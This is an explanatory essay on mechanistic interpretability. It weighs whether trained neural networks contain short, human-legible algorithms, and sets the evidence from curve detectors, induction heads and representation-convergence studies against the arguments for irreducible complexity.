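# Should we expect clean, human-legible algorithms inside trained neural networks?

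## What would count as a clean, legible algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, not from instructions a programmer wrote. Such networks now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, but nobody can state the procedure they follow for most of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. In a few networks, most of them small, researchers have found short algorithms that a person can read from beginning to end. Some researchers expect such algorithms to be the norm in other networks, some expect them to be the exception, and some expect a network to be legible only in places.

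A legible algorithm is a procedure that is short enough for a person to follow and that matches the network's internal computation step by step, as well as its outputs. A network can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

### How training produces a procedure nobody wrote

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts. A large language model has billions or even trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. Developers therefore start from random values, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, and give the model snippets of text with the task of predicting the next word. After each attempt a separate algorithm nudges the parameters in the direction that makes the right answer slightly more likely. The cycle repeats trillions of times.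 In symbols, each nudge is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L measures how wrong the predictions are, ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size.

People choose the network's architecture, the data, the task and this update rule, and can inspect all four, along with every parameter and intermediate value. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the obstacle to understanding is complexity, since nothing about the process is secret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

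The update rule does not require a network to learn a method that a person could follow. A tidy general procedure and a collection of special cases score the same if they make the same predictions. Many theorists believe that training favors simple functions, but Simon and colleagues list as an open problem what "simple" means here and whether this bias produces the kind of structure that interpretability researchers look for.

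### The parts of a network

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words: one common scheme, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back:

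h_after = h_before + attention output + MLP output

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal after attention brings in information from the word "baseball" earlier in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a grid of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number (such as replacing negative values with zero), and multiplies the result by another grid to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can ask how much each one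 contributed.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either with one neuron or with a direction across many. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also use "feature" for the internal pattern that represents the property. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This is perhaps because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share them. To separate the features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features.

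A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, one attention head marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and predicts C. Researchers test such explanations by ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing what fails. According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs, but the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models.

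### Problem, algorithm, implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that to understand an information-processing system, we should describe it at three levels: the problem it solves (which Marr confusingly called the "computational" level), the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a report on AI consciousness, illustrates the levels with the task of sorting a list of names.

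Suppose the names are on eight index cards. One method is to look through all eight for the alphabetically first name, lay that card down, look through the remaining seven for the next, and so on. That takes 28 comparisons. Another is to sort the cards into ordered pairs, merge the pairs into ordered fours, and merge the fours into one pile, comparing only the top cards each time. That takes at most 17 comparisons. Both methods solve the same problem and produce the same pile, but they are different algorithms. Each algorithm can also have different implementations, such as a person sorting by hand or a program on a laptop.

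In a trained network, the gap in knowledge is at the scheme's middle level, the algorithm. The bottom level is a long series of matrix multiplications on computer chips, and people know essentially everything about it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. People also wrote the training objective, which is the top level. But nobody specified the algorithm, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) stress in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

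Even at the top level, where we describe the problem a network solves, we can get the problem wrong. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It got 97% right when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. GPT-4 was trained to predict text, and it likely did better on 30 because that number appears more often than 29 in ordinary writing. An onlooker who described the problem as counting would miss this.

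### Four tests

A clean and legible account of a network has to be short, faithful, complete over the inputs of interest, and predictive on new ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of how short an explanation is: the number of things it posits, the number of bits it takes to write down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. They also depend on what the reader already knows, since "sort by surname" is a complete instruction only for someone who knows the alphabet. A shorter description can also be harder to understand, as when a document is compressed into a zip file.

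Faithfulness is how closely a proposed explanation, run or tested in place of the network, reproduces the network's behaviour. The weak form is matching the final answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a strong form, explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate values for each layer to closely match the network's actual activations over a stated range of inputs. In the index card example, the first method has the four earliest names in order halfway through, and the other four cards are still unsorted. The second method has two ordered piles of four just before its last merge. Somebody who sees only the finished pile cannot tell which method produced it, so a legible algorithm has to be faithful in the strong sense.

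Researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the network. To measure how necessary a circuit is, they switch it off and record the share of the network's task performance that is lost. To measure how sufficient it is, they leave it intact, overwrite everything else with activations from a reference input, and record the share that remains. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, and that it is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. A score in that range could reflect either a clean algorithm surrounded by clutter or a poor description that happens to work on the easy inputs.

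That is one reason to ask for completeness separately. An account may be exact for the prompts researchers studied but explain nothing about the rest of the task. One simple measure is coverage, the fraction of inputs on which intervening on the proposed parts changes the output by more than some threshold. Researchers who claim completeness have to specify the inputs in advance, because nearly any account is complete over a small enough set. The choice of threshold is also partly arbitrary.

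An explanation can also fit every known case because its author kept patching it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate success on the data that shaped an explanation from success on later data, much as machine-learning engineers separate training and test sets. They score explanations by fit minus complexity, so a patch raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than it adds complexity. Barez and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which people use the explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs and their accuracy is compared with that of people who never saw it. For example, the hypothesis that GPT-4 counts letters one at a time predicts its performance well on lists of thirty letters but badly on lists of twenty-nine.

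A description can pass some of these tests and fail others. Imagine a book that prints the product of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. A full description of it is a list of a million entries, which is faithful and complete but very long, and gives no help with 1,000 × 7. The claim "this book does long multiplication" is short and gets every entry right, but it is false about how the answers are produced, because the reader just looks them up. A misprint would reveal the error, since the book would give a wrong product where long multiplication gives the right one.

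A pocket calculator can pass all four. An engineer can describe how it adds in a few lines (align the digits, add column by column from the right, carry), and the description holds for sums nobody has entered. The description also has to include the limits of the display. On many eight-digit models, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.9999999, so "it does arithmetic" is shorter but incomplete.

A spell-checker with twenty rules and five thousand exceptions is hard to classify. One rule, "i before e except after c", works for "believe" and "receive" but fails for "weird" and "seize". The twenty rules are short and predict the spelling of most new words correctly, but they misdescribe what the program does whenever it consults the list of exceptions. The rules and the list together describe the program accurately and completely, but they are too long for anybody to hold in mind. Whether the program counts as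 legible depends on how much of its behavior the rules account for. Neural networks have a similar design, called a bag of heuristics, in which many narrow rules each add weight to certain answers and the total favors the right one, without any single general procedure.

### Present, findable, readable

Arguments about legibility often conflate three questions: whether a network contains a clean algorithm, whether current methods would find it, and whether a person could read it. Readers can easily mistake a "no" to one question for a "no" to another.

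Researchers can miss an algorithm that is present in a network. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and models in which other components take over the work of a part that has been switched off. In both cases, switching off a part (ablation) may do little or no damage even though that part was doing the job. Similarly, standard methods of brain research largely failed to explain a microprocessor, even though engineers know its design in full.

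Methods can also produce a description of an algorithm that the network does not use. Two research teams, one publishing in 2023 and the other in 2024, studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed seemingly valid explanations of the same model. Their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one must be wrong about the internal steps, however well it matches the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this conflict to motivate their framework.

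Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. These are units of information that recur across contexts and play a stable role but match no human category. An algorithm that uses such concepts could be short when measured in bits and still mean nothing to a reader. People may learn some of these concepts in time, as students learn the vocabulary of a new science, so an unreadable algorithm could become readable without any change to the network.

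Some philosophers doubt that there is a single answer to whether a network contains a given algorithm. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. They compare the case to biology, where researchers study organs, cells and molecules without calling any of these levels the real one. On their view, a decomposition is good to the extent that it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for some purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, against which people can measure their explanations. The disagreement matters less for legibility than it may seem. One can accept that many levels are useful and still hold that an account at a given level is right or wrong about the intermediate steps, such as whether the half-sorted cards lie in two ordered piles.

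### What the field takes for granted

Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description". According to Simon and colleagues, many researchers instead work from the assumptions that a network's activations encode the state of internal variables (the features), that successive layers combine these features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms that allow some level of human-understandable description. The third assumption is close to the claim in dispute.

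More specifically, researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, that features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network, that each of them matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler modules. Simon and colleagues call these assumptions linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality, and want a mathematical theory of training to establish where each holds or fails. The assumptions matter mostly for whether current methods would find an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find directions that are rarely active, so it could miss an orderly computation that uses curved or densely active representations.

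Barez and colleagues organise the field around four hypotheses that they say are not yet rigorously proven: superposition, linear representation, universality and privileged access. They favour a weak version of linear representation, in which only some concepts lie along directions. Researchers can often steer a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations, which supports the hypothesis, but they have also found features that no single direction captures. Universality holds that separately trained networks converge. Barez and colleagues find decent support for convergence on similar algorithms and weaker support for convergence on the same internal representations, where the results depend on how similarity is measured. If universality failed altogether, researchers would learn little about one network by studying another. Privileged access holds that a language model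 can report on its own internal states better than an outside observer of its behaviour could. Models do sometimes detect a concept that experimenters have injected into their activations. But in another experiment, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the field's largest assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under this principle, humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also call it a conjecture and accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

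## The view that legible algorithms are the norm

The best-known statement of this view is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The researchers spent thousands of hours studying neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

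Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The last of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. But although Olah and colleagues had expected a mess, they concluded that the typical neuron is understandable and that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

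Their most thorough example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curved edges at one orientation, and together the family covers the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew. At each point along the curve, a neuron's weights give it positive input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer that match the curve's direction there, and negative input from those that point the opposite way. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. The match was not complete, and many smaller weights in the trained network remain unexplained.

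A circuit for dog heads is more elaborate. It has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two inhibit each other over several layers, then feed neurons that respond to either. The network could instead have detected fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement.

The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They had found curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature in several image networks. They wrote that to confirm universality, researchers would have to show that the same features form in many models, with the same weights between them.

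The case for expecting legible algorithms elsewhere rests on the premises that training favours short rules over long lists, that networks trained on data from the same world end up similar, that researchers can read and change every number in a network, and that better tools have often revealed order in what looked like disorder.

### Rules are cheaper than lists

The rule for long multiplication takes far less space to write down than a table of a million products. If training penalises storage, the network should tend to end up with the rule.

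Furman develops this argument in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). The training data alone cannot favour a rule over a table that fits them equally well. Yet small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, first memorise the examples and later switch to a general method. Some other pressure must be at work. One candidate is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step:

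θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

This is the ordinary update rule with one addition, λ, which sets how strongly the weights shrink. A weight stays large only if updates from the data keep counteracting the shrinkage. A rule can need less total weight than a lookup table because it uses the same weights for every case, while the table needs separate weights for each entry.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a precise version for transformers that run the same layers in a loop, with a memory that grows as they run. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f, and let every weight be a multiple of a small step δ. Then, as K(f) grows, the ratio of the two sides below approaches 1:

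smallest possible sum of |θᵢ/δ|^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side adds up the weights, measured in steps, and p sets how heavily large weights count. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of one step each. The proof converts a network into a program by listing the non-zero weights and their positions, and converts a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the choice of which weights are non-zero.

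The theorem describes the smallest weights that could perform the task. Musat links weight decay to short programs only at the global optimum of training, which gradient descent may never reach. Furman also concedes that the evidence does not establish a consistent bias toward simplicity.

Even if training did find the shortest program, people might be unable to read it. Musat's construction encodes the program in the pattern of zeros, where a reader who didn't know the code would see no procedure. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A network can easily compute sums over thousands of numbers, which would be very laborious for a person. And some tasks have no short program. No rule yields the capital of every country from its name, so a network that can output them all has to store a list.

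Olah and colleagues grant that an understandable neuron need not be easy to understand. For example, one type of neuron puzzled them at first. It responds to fine detail on one side of its field of view and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not anticipated this feature, but it takes only one sentence to explain. Furman adds that compact programs reuse their parts. InceptionV1 uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, so understanding them once explains part of many circuits. Furman's argument works well where each part has one meaning, but it does not help much with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

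### One world, similar representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". If so, this would make legible algorithms more likely. As Simon and colleagues point out, features shared by many different networks should depend only on what those networks have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one network.

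Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. And a bias toward simple solutions keeps large models from learning needlessly complicated ones.

They also derive convergence mathematically in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns a vector f(a) for each observation a by judging which observations tend to occur close together. Under mild conditions, the best vectors satisfy

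f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If lemons appear near tea twice as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 2. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Pictures and captions then occur together equally often, and a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. The world is not like that, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge: it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech.

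To measure convergence in real models, Huh and colleagues found each dataset item's ten nearest neighbours according to each of two models and recorded the share in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. Better language models also had more neighbours in common with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, but the share reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong or weak.

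Later tests have weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more chance correlation, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairs of items and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed on which items are neighbours.

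Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then showed that this remaining agreement is coarse. The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures, so a photograph of a car might have had few other cars to match. With 15 million items to choose from, a vision model can pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, was much more stable. That comparison matters more for legibility, because a researcher who has understood one language model mostly wants to know whether the lessons carry over to another.

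Still, similar representations do not imply similar algorithms. The two ways of sorting index cards start with the same cards and end with the same pile. Nor do similar outputs imply similar representations. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix G,

W₂W₁x = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x

so the hidden layer can change from W₁x to GW₁x without any change in the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed such networks and found that either kind of similarity can occur without the other. They also found a partial reply. If a network has to keep working when noise disturbs its parameters, it has much less freedom in how it represents things, and its representations have to be specific to the task.

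In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested for shared algorithms more directly. They made variants of a network by altering only parts that do not matter for the task. If a second network runs the same algorithm, the variants should resemble it about as closely as they resemble the original. They first tested transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list, and others looked for duplicates by counting. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting.

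Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Tom". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies of the circuits had found the same division. On this task, universality therefore seems to hold within each family but not between the two, even though both learned to predict text.

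### Every number is available

Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that artificial neural networks are far easier to study than brains, which neuroscientists still understand only in part after decades of work. Researchers can record every artificial neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neuron the next day. They know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show. They can generate an input from scratch to excite a chosen neuron, which shows what causes the response and not only what accompanies it. They can also edit single weights, and researchers at different institutions can study the same network.

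There may also be less to study in an image network than in a brain. An image network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so copies of a neuron at different positions count as one. By Olah's figures, the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a small team to look at them all.

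Access to a network's internals does not settle which explanation is right, however. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. They also note that interpreting larger models can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

Defenders of the view have two answers to the objection that understanding a large network takes too much work. The first is to automate the work. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's call for research proposals, predicts that computers could eventually carry out the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, efficiently enough for the largest models. The second is to study a small model in place of a large one. Sun and Toneva's results suggest that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters can stand in for one with 2.8 billion on the task with the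 names. But doing the work faster does not help to choose between two explanations that fit equally well, unless it also produces an experiment that distinguishes them.

### Disorder that gave way

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable. Then researchers found curve detectors and dog-head circuits inside them. Furman argues that a theory that predicts opacity "makes the same prediction whether structure is absent or merely invisible", so the failure to see order was weak evidence that there was none. The same may be true of the many neurons that still look tangled, which Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), blames on flawed architectures and weak tools.

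The track record behind this argument is selective, because researchers publish the circuits they manage to explain. Furman writes that careful study tends to turn up something mechanistic, "at least when we can find anything". Better tools can also make apparent order disappear, as the corrected similarity scores did with much of the supposed convergence.

The best answer to the charge that the successes are selected is to test whether researchers can rebuild a network's behaviour from the pattern they report in its weights. An imagined pattern should fail this test, and Olah and colleagues did rebuild the curve detectors. Passing the test defends an individual finding against the charge of wishful thinking, but it doesn't show how many of the unexplained parts would also pass.

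### Predictions for larger models

If this view is right, the parts of a larger model should be at least as legible as those of a small one. Huh and colleagues predict that bigger models will be more likely to share a representation and more strongly biased toward simple solutions. If superposition is a way to save neurons, as Olah and colleagues suggest, a network with more neurons should need it less. Cammarata reports legible image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, with more specialised neurons in the larger ones. In the most optimistic case, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on each new model.

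None of this implies that a whole large model has a short description, since it stores more facts and performs more tasks. Even for one task, larger models may use more components to carry out the same algorithm, as Sun and Toneva note of the Pythia models. And when Koepke and colleagues reran the original test with newer language models, agreement with vision models levelled off instead of continuing to rise as predicted.

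Huh and colleagues limit the convergence argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. By that reasoning, general-purpose language models should be the best place to look for shared, orderly structure. But so far, researchers have found the most complete algorithms in small networks trained on a single task.

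## The view that legible algorithms are the exception

Sceptics argue that a small network trained on one task is easy to understand because the task is easy to describe. They think most of what a large network does has no short description, and that the clean algorithms found so far are exceptions.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. People understand the code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new problems. They also have every weight, yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people can briefly state a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, but not what it has learned. For the same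 reason, they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn.

For Lillicrap and Kording, success would be a language in which people could write a strong image classifier or Go player without training it. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues later built by hand meet this standard for one family of neurons, far short of a whole classifier. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand such networks, but also consider that this may be impossible or that only a superhuman AI could do it.

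In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws a similar moral from the history of AI, concluding that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, programs built on human knowledge lost to general methods that used more computation. But this history is about what programmers should build into their systems. A learning system could also have won by finding simple rules that the programmers had missed.

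### Too much to write down

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil good Go into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the rules of Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal. Suppose perfect play took a million rules, with the second counting half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top thousand rules would then account for only about half of the total importance.

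Much knowledge of the world consists of facts that don't follow from one another, like a list of capital cities. For example, adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, compares the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which is perhaps a paragraph long. It argues that if a paragraph could capture the model, developers could probably have built a far smaller one.

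A rough count gives a sense of the gap. At 500 numbers to a page, a printout of a trillion parameters would fill two billion pages. This overstates how much information the parameters hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings, which no rule can shorten, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter at most. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so a trillion parameters could hold

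(3.6 × 10¹² bits) / (24,000 bits per page) = 150 million pages

Reading 150 million pages would take about 1,700 years at two minutes a page, eight hours a day. The page count is a loose estimate because the models in the study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but even if it is a thousand times too high, there would still be 150,000 pages to read.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) also provides direct evidence that facts resist compression. It uses 1,400 factual questions whose answers a model cannot work out by reasoning. For example, someone who knows only that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about 9 bits of information to specify the year. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of similar size. Reasoning is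 different, because by one estimate that Li cites, the capability that developers fit into each parameter doubles every three and a half months.

Li explains the difference by dividing a model's parameters into three shares:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

These are the shares for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language. The division is an assumption, since Li did not locate the three shares inside any model. But if it is roughly right, only the share for facts has to be long.

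### A long list with a short way to read it

The book of a million products described earlier is long, but how it works can be explained in one sentence: the reader finds the right entry and copies it. A network's store of facts might work similarly, in which case a person could understand how the network recalls a fact without reading them all.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example. An MLP's first grid of weights combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the activation of a single neuron. A simple function then filters out weak, accidental activations. The second grid adds the direction for "in San Francisco" to the output. The same step can retrieve many facts. Let each subject have a vector k and each associated fact a vector v, and store them all in one matrix:

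W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

If the k vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then Wk₁ = v₁, Wk₂ = v₂, and so on. One multiplication is enough to look up any stored fact.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors at right angles, so a network that stores more facts must let them overlap. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the limit for a single matrix, which can store p associations up to about

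p log p = d²/2

For d = 1,000, that is about 46,000 facts instead of 1,000. The procedure is still one multiplication, but each weight now helps store many facts, so a reader can no longer point to the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Real models are also messier than the example. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents a similar mechanism as an idealised case and acknowledges that superposition may make readers doubt it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs are key to storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen models rely more on attention. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may identify one route by which a model recalls a fact about Paris and miss others that contribute.

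The reply works best for facts that a model can look up by name, and much less well for judgements, such as whether a Go position is strong or whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who argued in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. That is some evidence against simple rules, but a rule that is hard to invent can still be easy to follow once written down. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual cases, and a summary that leaves them out fails where mistakes are most dangerous.

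### Leftovers from training

Even a network that runs a short algorithm may contain parts that have nothing to do with it. *Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023) compares such parts to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, and to junk DNA. Early in training, a language model predicts words mostly from short runs of neighbouring words, and only later learns more complex linguistic patterns. Parts that served the early stage may survive into the finished model. A researcher who studies only the finished model may then invent a purpose for them. Switching a part off (ablation) does not fully solve the problem, because it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically.

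Saphra's argument is more relevant to whether researchers would find an algorithm than to whether one exists, because a description of the algorithm can leave out any part that does nothing. Saphra also grants that researchers can establish simple claims from the finished model alone, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property. For other claims, Saphra recommends repeating the analysis on copies of the model saved during training.

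Researchers can also test whether a suspected by-product matters by preventing it from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study that Saphra co-wrote, did this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. The researchers added a term to the training objective:

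L = L_prediction + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages these links, and a negative λ encourages them. When the researchers discouraged the links throughout training, the model failed to develop complex grammatical abilities, so it needed the links for those abilities. But encouraging them throughout made the final model worse, and discouraging them for only the first 3,000 steps made it better, although this advantage faded in longer runs. The readable structure therefore also competed with something else useful to the model.

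Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, ran a similar test on another readable structure, neurons in image networks that respond mainly to one class of object. They penalised this selectivity during training and reduced it by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. A network can therefore perform well without such neurons, though a network trained without the penalty may still use the ones it has.

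Ablation can help researchers tell leftover parts from working ones when they also know how those parts changed during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated sequences, in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Of all the heads that qualified either early in training or at the end, only about a third qualified both times. Some early heads had become "attention sinks", which attend to the first token whatever the text, and the task no longer depended on them. Others had switched to detecting repeated tokens, and the task still depended on them, although Xu's screen for induction heads no longer identified them.

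In other cases, a finished circuit works but its structure doesn't show how it developed. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia models on the task in which "Ann" appears twice and the right answer is "Tom". After 2,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters favoured the right name on only 32% of prompts, worse than guessing, even as its general predictions improved. Some attention heads were already copying the repeated name into the answer. The head that later suppresses this name was directing less than 1% of its attention to the name's second appearance, compared with 93% at the end of training. Transplanting the mature head's parameters into the early model closed 35% of the gap to its final performance, and the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger models. The suppressing head developed later and offsets the copying,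 although the finished circuit may look like a planned division of labour. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first.

### Comparisons with weather and brains

Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and economists forecast inflation without following every purchase. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems of the same kind, with huge numbers of parts and many weak connections, and that researchers should study them from the top down. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, so individual parts may reveal little. (Structurally different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which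 biologists call degeneracy.)

Lillicrap and Kording are more pessimistic about high-level summaries. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their histories soon stop mattering, but each nerve cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They therefore doubt that any compact description of a brain could perform the brain's more complicated tasks. If they are right, the success of weather forecasting gives little reason to expect simple laws for large networks at any level.

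Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, draws the opposite lesson from biology. Biologists still try to understand organisms, and Potts, like Olah, expects networks to be easier to understand than living things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that natural selection, like training, did not favor readability. Limits on energy and space gave organisms structure anyway, and limits on the number and size of weights may do the same for networks.

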